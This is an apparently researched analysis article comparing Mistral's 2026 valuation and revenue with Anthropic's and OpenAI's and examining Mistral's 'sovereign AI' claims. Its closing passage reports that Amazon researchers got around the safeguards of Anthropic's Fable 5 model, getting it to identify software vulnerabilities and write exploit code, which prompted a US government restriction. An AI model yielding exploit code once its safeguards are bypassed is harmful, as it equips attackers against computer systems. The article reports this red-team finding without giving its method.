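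Companies can buy Mistral's products without investing in it. Airbus and HSBC are customers but do not appear among the investors. Microsoft agreed in July to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing capacity but did not join the round. Orders from shareholders are also weaker evidence of demand than orders from other customers, because shareholders have a reason to help a business they partly own. Mistral has not said how much of its revenue comes from its shareholders. Without that figure, its sales to other customers are a better guide to demand than the investor list.

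The investors' other motives may also have raised the price. Suppose Samsung invested €500 million and expected €50 million in benefits from the partnership that an ordinary customer would not receive. It could then afford to pay €500 million for shares worth €450 million to a financial investor. If the other investors accepted the same price, Mistral would be valued at €21.3 billion instead of €19.2 billion, an increase of about €2.1 billion from a €50 million benefit to one investor.

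Samsung also had little financial reason to bargain hard. Its operating profit for the first nine months of 2026 was 254 trillion won, or about €160 billion, so even a €1 billion investment would equal less than two days of profit. ASML's €1.3 billion investment was much larger relative to its size, at 4% of its annual sales. Politics affected at least the timing of the Samsung deal. According to Han, Samsung signed the partnership to coincide with a summit between the French and South Korean presidents, and the companies exchanged the investment agreement in front of both leaders at the Élysée Palace.

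This doesn't show that Samsung set a price that other investors would have refused. In June, a month before the press linked Samsung to the round, Bloomberg reported a valuation of roughly €20 billion. Fifteen financial investors also took part, presumably at the same price per share, as is normal within one round. Most of them already owned shares, so they had a reason to welcome a high valuation. Advent and the BlackRock funds were new investors, and neither has announced a commercial deal with Mistral. Their decision to invest is the best available evidence that the price made sense on financial grounds alone. The strength of that evidence depends on how much they invested and whether they received protection against losses, which would make a high price easier to accept.

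## How large is the gap with OpenAI and Anthropic?

When Mistral announced its round, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had last been valued at about 40 times as much as Mistral, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, at about 35 times as much. Both American companies have since sold shares at higher prices. By early December 2026, Anthropic, by then a listed company, was worth about 88 times as much as Mistral, and OpenAI about 52 times as much.

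### The comparison on the day of the round

Landauro and Howcroft compared Mistral with Anthropic at $965 billion and OpenAI at $852 billion. Mistral's €21 billion was worth $24.4 billion at that day's exchange rate, which gives:

- Anthropic: 965 ÷ 24.4 = 39.5
- OpenAI: 852 ÷ 24.4 = 34.9

Anthropic (2026) announced on 28 May 2026 that it had raised $65 billion in its Series H at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. Large cloud companies, including Amazon, had promised $15 billion of that before the round.

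OpenAI (2026) announced on 31 March that it had completed a round valuing it at $852 billion post-money, for which investors had pledged $122 billion of "committed capital". Committed capital is money that investors have agreed to pay, sometimes on conditions. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026).

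All three valuations are post-money, but Mistral's was new, while Anthropic's was more than three months old and OpenAI's more than five. The French Tech Journal wrote in its report on the round that Anthropic's planned listing could value it at up to $2 trillion. A week later, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reported that investors had offered to value OpenAI at $1.2 trillion. At those prices, Anthropic would have been worth 82 times as much as Mistral and OpenAI 49 times, so the ratios of 40 and 35 probably understated the gap even in September.

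### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share on 18 November 2026, the evening before its shares began trading on Nasdaq. The price was above the initial range of $70 to $78 (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). This valued the company at about $1.49 trillion on a fully diluted basis, according to a Financial Times figure cited in Dina (2026), *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*. Over the summer, before AI shares fell, investors had expected a valuation of $2 trillion.

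The price has moved a great deal since. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) gives the first day's opening and closing prices and market values, which imply about 18 billion shares. The market values in the last two rows below are that number of shares multiplied by later prices. The late-November low comes from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), and the December price from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

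| Anthropic's share price | Market value | Multiple of Mistral's September valuation |
|---|---|---|
| $83.00 (offer price, 18 November) | $1.49 trillion | 61 |
| $111.50 (first trade, 19 November) | $2.01 trillion | 82 |
| $97.17 (close, 19 November) | $1.75 trillion | 72 |
| $73.85 (low, late November) | $1.33 trillion | 54 |
| $119.68 (close, early December) | $2.15 trillion | 88 |

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, adding about $260 billion to its market value. That increase was more than ten times Mistral's valuation in September.

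Mistral's valuation is the same in every row because its shares do not trade, so the changes in the ratio look more meaningful than they are. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large Nasdaq-listed companies, fell 13% between early October and Anthropic's listing. Investors negotiating with Mistral in mid-November might well have offered less than they had in September.

### OpenAI's latest price and delayed listing

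OpenAI has also raised money since September. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, reported that the company had received about $11 billion by 6 November, the first part of a round with a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion. Adding that cash gives a valuation of about $1.26 trillion, 52 times Mistral's.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the new price was almost 50% higher than in March. The rise from the post-money valuation of $852 billion to the new pre-money valuation is 47%. By the same measure, Mistral's existing shares rose 54% to 56%, depending on whether its valuation was €21 billion or €21.3 billion, but over a year rather than OpenAI's seven months.

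OpenAI's new valuation is less firmly established than Anthropic's because OpenAI has had trouble finding enough investors who will accept it. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that in September OpenAI originally sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. It later cut this to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, then gave investors more time to commit. Friar disputes part of this account, saying the higher valuation came from a media report, not from OpenAI.

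A stock market listing would test OpenAI's valuation. The company had filed confidentially for one by the middle of 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, and in September Reuters still expected it within the year. OpenAI has since delayed the listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

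### How much money each company raised

Early reports of Anthropic's listing, such as *Anthropic’s $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills* (Cirrone and Chu, 2026), put its size at $81.3 billion. That is the value of the 980 million shares in the original offer, which Anthropic (2026) announced with the price. The banks running the sale then used an option to buy 147 million more. Anthropic's closing statement (2026) put the total at $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to selling shareholders. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price in a private placement. Anthropic therefore received about $117.6 billion before fees.

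| Share sale | Money for the company | Multiple of Mistral's round | Share of the company sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, Series D, September 2026 | $3.5 billion | 1 | 14% |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122 billion, partly conditional | 35 | 14% |
| Anthropic, Series H, May 2026 | $65 billion | 19 | 7% |
| OpenAI, first part of new round, November 2026 | $11 billion | 3 | 1% |
| Anthropic, listing and private placement, November 2026 | $117.6 billion | 34 | 8% |

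Anthropic's listing and placement brought in about 18 times as much as all the equity Mistral has raised in its five main rounds. Even the closed part of OpenAI's new round, which the press treated as a disappointment, is three times the size of Mistral's record round. The two American companies raised $217 billion in the first half of 2026, or 43% of all start-up investment worldwide, according to Crunchbase data cited in *Mistral raises three billion and Anthropic raises 65* (2026), a blog post on the round.

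A company with a higher valuation can raise more money for the same stake, as the last column of the table shows. At the listing price, Anthropic could raise $14.9 billion by selling 1% of itself, over four times the whole of Mistral's Series D. Mistral received about $250 million for each 1% it sold. Even if Mistral had found investors with $65 billion to match its rivals' fundraising, they would have owned about three quarters of the company at its September share price.

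### How the gap has changed since 2023

The table below compares Mistral's valuation at four of its funding rounds with each rival's valuation in its latest completed deal at the time, except in the last row, which compares Mistral's September valuation with the rivals' November ones. OpenAI's 2025 valuation comes from The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026), and Anthropic's comes from the announcement of its $13 billion Series F (Anthropic, 2025). The 2023 and 2024 figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from press reports from those years and are less certain.

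| Date | Mistral | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI ÷ Mistral | Anthropic ÷ Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | $0.26 billion | about $29 billion | about $4 billion | about 110 | about 16 |
| June 2024 | $6.2 billion | about $86 billion | about $18 billion | 14 | 3 |
| September 2025 | $13.7 billion | $300 billion | $183 billion | 22 | 13 |
| September 2026 | $24.4 billion | $852 billion | $965 billion | 35 | 40 |
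| November 2026 | $24.4 billion | $1.26 trillion | $1.49 trillion | 52 | 61 |

The comparison excludes Mistral's Series A of December 2023 because OpenAI and Anthropic were then negotiating valuations far above their last completed ones, and using either set of valuations would be misleading.

Mistral came closest to its rivals in mid-2024, when it was worth about a third as much as Anthropic. Its valuation has roughly quadrupled in dollars since then, while Anthropic's had grown about 80-fold by the time of its listing. The gap with OpenAI has widened more slowly and is still smaller than in June 2023, when Mistral was newly founded and had no product.

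The dates in the table favour Mistral because all but the last fall just after it raised money, and the ratio climbs between its rounds. OpenAI's October 2024 round, at $157 billion, raised its valuation from 14 to 25 times Mistral's, and its March 2025 round raised it to 48 times. Mistral's Series C then brought the ratio down to 22.

The same thing happened with Anthropic in 2026. Its valuation in February was $380 billion, according to Quartz (2026), or 28 times Mistral's Series C valuation. The ratio rose to 70 after Anthropic's Series H in May, then fell to 40 with Mistral's September announcement, although Anthropic's valuation had not changed.

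Comparing valuations from about the same time gives a fairer measure of the trend. Anthropic and Mistral announced rounds a week apart in September 2025, when Anthropic was worth 13 times as much as Mistral. Mistral's next round and Anthropic's listing were ten weeks apart, and at those valuations Anthropic was worth 61 times as much. The ratio grew more than fourfold in little over a year. This comparison doesn't show how much of the increase is due to Anthropic's revenue growth.

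### How exact are the ratios?

Anthropic's valuation varies with the number of shares counted. Cirrone and Chu's headline figure of $1.3 trillion is 13% below the fully diluted $1.49 trillion, probably because it leaves out shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* showed a market capitalisation of $1.27 trillion when the shares were at $96 during the first day of trading. The fully diluted figure at that price would be about $1.73 trillion.

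The fully diluted figure is more comparable to Mistral's valuation, which probably also counts promised shares. Using the narrower count for Anthropic but not Mistral would reduce the ratio at the listing price from 61 to 53.

A private valuation is also hard to compare with a market price. In September, special rights for the newest investors could have inflated all three companies' valuations, but shares bought on the stock market carry no such rights. If these rights made Mistral's valuation 10% too high, Anthropic at its listing price was worth 67 times as much as Mistral. Anthropic's market price is also set by a fairly small group of buyers and sellers, because the company sold only about 6% of its shares in the public offering and early owners usually have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell. This may be one reason the price has moved so sharply.

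Mistral's valuation is in euros, and every ratio for late 2026 uses the exchange rate of 8 September. Changes in that rate matter less than the other corrections: if the euro rose by 5% against the dollar, the ratio of 61 would fall to 58. None of these corrections would bring the gap with Anthropic back to its September level. Even at the late-November low and with the narrower share count, Anthropic was worth about 47 times as much as Mistral.

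### Was the round a "rounding error"?

The French Tech Journal wrote that "€3 billion kinda feels like a rounding error" next to the American figures. It was comparing the amount Mistral had raised with a mix of fundraising and valuation figures: the roughly $100 billion Anthropic had already raised in 2026, the $2 trillion valuation Anthropic might reach when it lists, and OpenAI's $852 billion valuation.

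Mistral's $3.5 billion round is close to a literal rounding error compared with the money Anthropic has raised. Anthropic's two rounds of 2026 before September totaled $95 billion, so rounding that to "around $100 billion" added $5 billion, more than Mistral's entire round. Still, $3.5 billion is nearly 4% of $95 billion, which is small but noticeable in any precise total. It is under 0.2% of a $2 trillion valuation, but that compares one year's new cash with the value of a whole company.

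The term "rounding error" fits Mistral's valuation less well than the amount it raised. In September, Mistral was valued at $24.4 billion, or 2.5% of Anthropic's $965 billion. Mistral's valuation is too large to disappear when Anthropic's is rounded to the nearest $10 billion. In November, some outlets reported Anthropic's listing valuation as $1.49 trillion and others as $1.5 trillion. That $10 billion difference is nearly three times what Mistral raised, but less than half of Mistral's September valuation.

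## How much of the gap does revenue explain?

Revenue explains almost all of the gap. In November 2026, OpenAI was worth 52 times as much as Mistral and had about 50 times the yearly revenue that Mistral expected to reach by December. Anthropic was worth 61 times as much as Mistral and had about 80 times that expected revenue. Investors therefore paid about the same for each dollar of OpenAI's revenue as for each dollar of Mistral's forecast, and less for each dollar of Anthropic's.

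The comparison rests on the revenue multiple, which is a company's valuation divided by its yearly revenue. For any two companies:

ratio of valuations = ratio of revenues × ratio of revenue multiples

This is true by definition. It separates the effect of selling less from the effect of a lower valuation per dollar of sales, but it can't explain why Mistral sells less.

### The revenue figures

Booked revenue is the income a company has recorded for a past period. Anthropic and OpenAI usually report a "run rate" or "annualised revenue", which is calculated like ARR but includes revenue from customers who pay by use and have no ongoing contract.

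| Company | Amount | Period or date | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | about $20 million | January 2025 | ARR, outside estimate |
| Mistral | about $400 million | January 2026 | ARR, outside estimate |
| Mistral | $1 billion | December 2026 | ARR, company forecast |
| Anthropic | $4.6 billion | all of 2025 | booked |
| Anthropic | $47 billion | May 2026 | run rate |
| Anthropic | $33.2 billion | January to September 2026 | booked |
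| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | July to September 2026 | booked |
| Anthropic | about $80 billion | end of October 2026 | run rate, outside estimate |
| OpenAI | $6.7 billion | April to June 2026 | booked, press report |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | July to September 2026 | booked, press report |
| OpenAI | about $50 billion | end of September 2026 | annualised, press report |
| OpenAI | $50 billion | end of November 2026 | annualised, press report |

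Both estimates for Mistral come from Asplund's *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI*, written for the research firm Sacra. Anthropic's booked figures come from its listing documents, as reported in Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) and Sacra's *Anthropic*. The October estimate also comes from Sacra's *Anthropic*. Fortune (2026) reported the May run rate.

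OpenAI gave investors its third-quarter results on 10 November. The Information reported the revenue in *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, and Dina (2026) adds the second-quarter and September figures in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The November figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report cited in The News International's *OpenAI unveils l fourth-quarter internal revenue targets* (2026).

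Anthropic is growing so fast that its valuation multiple depends heavily on which revenue figure is used. Its listing valuation of $1.49 trillion was 42 times its booked revenue for the twelve months to September, 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, and 19 times its October run rate. Only the run-rate multiple is comparable with a multiple of Mistral's ARR.

### Splitting the gap into revenue and multiple

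Using Mistral's September valuation of $24.4 billion and its rivals' November valuations, the multiples are:

- Mistral, on forecast December ARR: 24.4 ÷ 1.0 = 24
- Mistral, on January ARR: 24.4 ÷ 0.4 = 61
- Anthropic, on October run rate: 1,490 ÷ 80 = 19
- OpenAI, on September run rate: 1,260 ÷ 50 = 25

Mistral's lower multiple is based on revenue it had not yet earned at the time of the round, and its higher one is based on revenue from eight months earlier. If ARR grew at a steady rate from $400 million in January to $1 billion in December, it was about $730 million on 8 September, which gives a multiple of 33.

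| Mistral ARR used | Anthropic: revenue ratio × multiple ratio | OpenAI: revenue ratio × multiple ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (December forecast) | 80 × 0.76 = 61 | 50 × 1.03 = 52 |
| $730 million (September, interpolated) | 109 × 0.56 = 61 | 68 × 0.76 = 52 |
| $400 million (January estimate) | 200 × 0.31 = 61 | 125 × 0.41 = 52 |

Because the two factors multiply, logarithms give each one's share of the gap. With the December forecast, revenue accounts for 99% of the gap with OpenAI and the multiple for 1%. Revenue accounts for 107% of the gap with Anthropic. At Mistral's multiple, Anthropic would be worth 80 times as much as Mistral, but its lower multiple reduces that to 61 times. The other two rows use a smaller ARR for Mistral, so revenue's share is even larger.

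Anthropic's share price has since risen. Its market value in early December was $2.15 trillion, or 27 times its October revenue, slightly above Mistral's multiple of 24. At that value, revenue still accounted for 98% of the gap. Anthropic's true multiple was probably lower, because its revenue has likely grown since October.

The split was different on the day of Mistral's announcement, when both rivals' valuations were months old. Anthropic's $965 billion valuation was 21 times its May run rate. It was 40 times Mistral's valuation, with 47 times the revenue and 0.84 times the multiple. OpenAI's $852 billion valuation dated from March. Dina's figures put its first-quarter revenue at about $5.7 billion, or $23 billion a year, which gives a multiple of 38. OpenAI's valuation was therefore 35 times Mistral's, with 23 times the revenue and about 1.5 times the multiple. Multiplying a quarter by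 four understates OpenAI's revenue at the end of March, and so overstates its multiple.

A difference in accounting makes Anthropic look cheaper than it is. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services and keep part of the price. Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through these cloud services, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026).

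Anthropic's costs suggest that this effect is limited. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company spent $3.17 billion, or 19% of revenue, on sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of 2026. If that figure includes the partners' share, as the category's name suggests, subtracting the share would reduce Anthropic's revenue by at most 19%. Its multiple at the listing would then be at most 23, still no higher than Mistral's.

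### Is Mistral on course for $1 billion?

Mistral's forecast has been stable. *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the company expected monthly revenue of $80 million by the end of the year. That is $960 million a year, 4% below the $1 billion that Bergqvist gave in September. Mensch told CNBC that month that he expected to beat the target if trends continued, The French Tech Journal reported.

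ARR has to grow by about 9% a month to get from $400 million in January to $1 billion in December. Asplund's estimates imply that it grew 28% a month in 2025, so Mistral can reach the target with much slower growth. But the starting point is an estimate. If Mistral ended the year at $800 million, the September valuation would be 31 times ARR instead of 24.

The $1 billion forecast is a single total for all of Mistral's businesses. In October, FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026) described Mistral as trying to secure several sources of income by combining models, computing capacity and software. The mix matters because renting out computers usually earns less profit per dollar of sales than software does. Suppose $300 million of the forecast came from rented compute and investors valued that part at eight times revenue, or $2.4 billion. The businesses earning the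 other $700 million would have to be worth $22 billion, or 31 times revenue.

Microsoft has agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing capacity, and it is unclear whether the December forecast includes any of that money. If it does, Mistral could reach $1 billion with much weaker demand for its models than it would otherwise need.

### Growth and losses

Investors usually pay a higher multiple for a company that grows faster, because they expect its revenue to catch up with the price sooner. Over the past year Anthropic has grown much faster than Mistral or OpenAI. Its third-quarter revenue was about twelve times that of a year earlier, while OpenAI's almost tripled. Mistral's ARR needs to grow at a pace of about 2.7 times a year to meet its target.

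In recent months, however, Anthropic's growth has slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Its run rate rose from $65 billion in July to an estimated $80 billion in October, a pace that would multiply it by 2.3 over a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November, so it hardly grew in between unless the two reports used different measures. Mistral's expected growth is therefore close to Anthropic's latest pace, which helps explain why their multiples are not far apart.

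Losses are harder to reconcile with the prices. In the third quarter, OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, or $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, while Anthropic had an adjusted operating profit of 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, about 3% of revenue, once its adjusted figure is corrected to include employee shares and charitable contributions that did not use cash. Yet investors paid a higher multiple for OpenAI in November than for Anthropic at its listing.

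Anthropic's net loss is a misleading measure of its business. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94 billion of that was an accounting charge. Anthropic had financed itself partly with notes that convert into shares. When its shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and the company had to record the increase as a loss although it paid no cash. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in those nine months. Franzen notes that the timing of payments from customers and to suppliers helped cash flow in the first half of the year.

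Anthropic's finances have improved quickly. It had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). Mistral's forecast covers only revenue, so it can't show whether Mistral's finances are closer to Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

### Consumers and business customers

Business customers are often worth more than consumers because they spend more and can increase their spending as they find new uses. In June, the financial data company PitchBook (2026) estimated that businesses supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue. It rated Anthropic 8.2 out of 10 for business quality and OpenAI 4.8. OpenAI has since shifted toward business customers, who supplied more than half of its revenue in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026).

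PitchBook greatly underestimated how fast Anthropic's existing customers were increasing their spending. It put net revenue retention, which is a group of customers' current spending as a percentage of what the same group spent a year earlier, at 140%. The figure from Anthropic's listing documents was about 900%, so these customers spent about nine times as much as a year before.

Mistral also sells mainly to businesses, but to far fewer of them. It has more than 125 large customers, so even if they supplied all of its forecast $1 billion in revenue, each would pay less than $8 million a year on average. The true average is lower still, because Mistral also sells subscriptions to individuals. More than 1,900 companies had each spent at least $1 million with Anthropic in the year to September, and about 250 had spent at least $10 million. Losing ten typical large customers could reduce Mistral's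 revenue by several percent but would barely change Anthropic's.

Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is roughly $8 billion, or eight times Mistral's forecast ARR. Most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its products, so these buyers can reduce their spending quickly.

### Do investors expect the winner to take most of the market?

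At the November prices, Mistral's multiple was about the same as OpenAI's and higher than Anthropic's. If investors had expected one or two companies to earn most of the profit in AI, as happens in some technology markets, they would have paid a higher multiple for the leaders than for a smaller competitor, because the leaders' revenue would be more likely to last and grow.

Competition may keep any one company from dominating. Sacra reports that many companies use both Anthropic and OpenAI and shift work between them when a new model performs better. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, although total revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. Chinese developers also offer open-weight models that other companies can host at lower cost.

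The leaders' advantage may already show in their revenue. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had a run rate above $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. That one product earned about six times as much as all of Mistral at around the same time. If customers are willing to pay for the best coding model but much less so for the next best, a modest difference in quality can produce a very large difference in sales. Investors can then value every dollar of revenue equally and still give the leaders nearly all of the market's total value.

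### Is thinner European capital to blame?

Europe has less money for growing companies than the United States. Economists at the International Monetary Fund calculated in 2024 that venture capital investment in the European Union had averaged about 0.3% of GDP over the previous decade, less than a third of the American level. In *The scale-up gap*, published the same year, the European Investment Bank found that fast-growing EU companies had raised about half as much by their tenth year as comparable companies in San Francisco.

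A shortage of capital could lower the price investors are willing to pay for Mistral's shares, or it could limit how much Mistral raises and so slow the growth of its business. Mistral's investors, who came from several continents, paid at least as much per dollar of revenue as Anthropic's did, so the multiples show no sign of a lower price.

Having less money than its rivals in 2024 and 2025 could plausibly have left Mistral with weaker models, fewer customers and the revenue gap of 2026, because AI companies have to spend heavily on computing before they can sell a better model. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about one and a half times all the equity Mistral had ever raised.

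But revenue also attracts investment. Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from $4 billion in July 2025 to more than $9 billion in January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. It raised $65 billion later, when its run rate had reached $47 billion. A European company with the same sales could probably have attracted American money too, as Mistral did with much lower sales. European capital markets may have slowed Mistral's early growth, but they are a weak explanation for the part of the gap that opened in 2026.

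### The case that Mistral is overpriced

At Anthropic's listing multiple, Mistral's forecast ARR would have valued it at about $18.6 billion, 24% below the round's valuation. The same multiple applied to its estimated September ARR of $730 million gives $13.6 billion, almost exactly its valuation a year earlier. Mistral sells less capable models, has fewer customers and has grown more slowly than Anthropic, so a higher multiple is hard to justify on those grounds. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?* described Mistral in June as clearly behind in large language models. FrenchWeb judged in October that preliminary results for its new model, Large 4, were still below those of the best American systems.

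A higher multiple is normal for a small company, however, because its sales can grow many times over without needing a large share of the world market. In Asplund's comparison from early 2026, the smaller companies had higher multiples. Mistral's was about 34, and Cohere, a Canadian company that also sells private AI systems to businesses, had a multiple of 29. Anthropic's was 27 and OpenAI's was 25. Some customers also choose Mistral for control over their data, so its sales depend less on having the best model.

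In Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026), Mensch predicted that Mistral's models would catch up with those of the American companies within months. Mistral doesn't need to do that to justify its multiple, but its sales do need to keep growing quickly after 2026, which would be difficult if it fell further behind.

### The case that the American companies are overpriced

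Anthropic and OpenAI need enormous future sales to justify their valuations. Suppose each of the three companies is worth six times its revenue in five years, as a mature software company might be, and investors want a return of 20% a year until then. Each valuation then has to grow about 2.5-fold:

| Company | Valuation needed in five years | Yearly revenue needed | Multiple of revenue used above |
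|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | $61 billion | $10 billion | 10 |
| OpenAI | $3.1 trillion | $520 billion | 10 |
| Anthropic | $3.7 trillion | $620 billion | 8 |

The required growth rates are similar, at 50% to 60% a year, but the required revenues differ greatly. Anthropic would need nearly as much revenue as Amazon had in 2024, and OpenAI would need almost as much at the same time. Mistral would need revenue equal to less than 1% of the other two companies' combined total. The calculation leaves out shares the companies will issue in later rounds. Counting them would raise the revenue all three need, probably Mistral's most.

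Spending commitments add to the risk. Anthropic has agreed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. Half of that is due before 2031, an average of about $105 billion a year, which is well above its current run rate. By the end of September, customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue. If demand fell, Anthropic would still have to pay for much of the capacity.

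OpenAI has less room to miss its targets because its losses already exceed its revenue. Its annualised revenue at the end of November was nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter, which implies a target of about $62 billion. Its November valuation was 20 times that target and 25 times its actual annualised revenue.

Such figures have led to warnings of an AI bubble, in which investors pay high prices mainly because they expect others to pay more later. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that lenders fear AI companies have borrowed too much without a clear path to profit, and that several technology companies recently dropped plans to go public. Observers have compared the spending to the nineteenth-century American railway boom, when many investors lost money even though the railways proved useful.

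The best defense of Anthropic is that its revenue already exceeds its adjusted operating costs. At the end of September, before its listing, it also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice the $70 billion of commitments due over the following year. OpenAI's revenue doesn't cover its costs, though its loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09 in one quarter.

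If AI shares fell, investors would probably pay less for Mistral too, because they often base their offers for private companies on the multiples of listed ones such as Anthropic. Mistral would therefore not necessarily look better by comparison. If all three companies' multiples halved, the ratios between them would stay the same, but Mistral would have to sell twice as large a stake to raise another €3 billion.

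## What does Mistral mean by sovereign AI, and how independent is it?

Mistral calls its products "sovereign AI", but how much control customers get depends on where they run the model. A customer that runs an open-weight Mistral model on its own servers can keep using it for years, whatever an American or Chinese supplier decides. If it uses Mistral's cloud instead, it depends on a French company rather than an American one, and Mistral depends on American chips.

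### Mistral's definition

In the funding announcement, Mistral AI defines sovereignty as control in four areas:

- data, which stays inside the organisation's boundaries
- models, which the customer can control and adapt
- compute (processing capacity), which is private and predictable
- systems in production (AI in daily use), which the customer can fully control and audit

All four parts of Mistral's definition describe an organisation's control over its own systems. None concerns the supplier's nationality, its owners or the origin of its chips. A bank in Texas could meet the definition using an American data centre. In European politics, sovereign AI usually means AI that a country can keep running without a foreign supplier's permission. A system can meet Mistral's definition but not this broader one, for example if it needs new foreign chips every few years.

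Mistral also says that it is the only company in the world building the "full stack" of open-weight models, infrastructure and finished products. This is wrong, because China's Alibaba releases the open-weight Qwen models, runs a large cloud business and sells AI products. The claim is much stronger if it is limited to Europe.

### Running a model on the customer's own servers

A defence ministry that wants an AI model to search classified reports can install the model's weights on servers in its own building, along with software that passes users' questions to the model. Sacra's *Mistral Pivoting to Sovereign Platform* describes Mistral's version of this service as packaged software for the customer's own chips, sold with annual licences and installation work.

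The ministry can then disconnect the servers from the internet, so its reports and questions never leave the building. Mistral can't read them, change the model or switch it off. The ministry can also keep the same version for as long as it likes, which is useful if it has to test and approve every system before use.

In return, the ministry has to buy and run the hardware. Mistral Large 3, the company's flagship model of December 2025, has 675 billion parameters, according to Le Recul's *Mistral héberge désormais un modèle chinois*. The weights take up 675 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights need at least five chips. A standard server with eight chips has 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves about 450 gigabytes for requests in progress. The ministry also needs specialists to maintain the system and enough spare capacity for busy hours.

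Banks have an additional reason to want open weights. DORA, an EU law on the resilience of financial firms, has required them since January 2025 to plan how they would leave any technology supplier that supports an important function. A bank that uses an open-weight model can move it to another host, whereas with a closed model it would have to switch to a different one and repeat its tests.

### What changes in Mistral's cloud

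A customer of Mistral's cloud sends each request to machines that Mistral operates. The customer doesn't have to buy hardware, but it has to trust Mistral with its data and rely on Mistral to keep the service running.

Since August 2026, customers have been able to choose whether Mistral processes their requests in Europe or the United States. Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) still allows data to leave the chosen region in "limited, safeguarded transfers" to sub-processors, which are outside companies that handle data for Mistral. Fame Systems' *Mistral Lays Groundwork for Data Sovereignty With Regional AI Inference* (2026) adds that the choice of region covers inference but not account data, billing or usage statistics. This may be acceptable to a bank but not to a defence ministry, because usage statistics alone could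 show when a unit was unusually busy.

Customers can pay extra for a guaranteed level of service, which Le Recul puts at 99.5% availability, or up to about 44 hours of downtime a year. This commercial promise offers little protection if a government orders one of Mistral's suppliers to stop supplying it.

Mistral says most of its customers run its models in "their own data centers and cloud environments", but a company's "cloud environment" is often space it rents from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. French hosts are also available. Dassault Systèmes announced in *A New Era of Sovereign AI* that its cloud subsidiary, Outscale, would offer two Mistral products.

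### The American order of June 2026

Mistral's argument grew stronger on 12 June 2026, when the American government restricted access to Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had been released three days earlier. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defending computer systems.

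Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government feared that hostile users could do the same.

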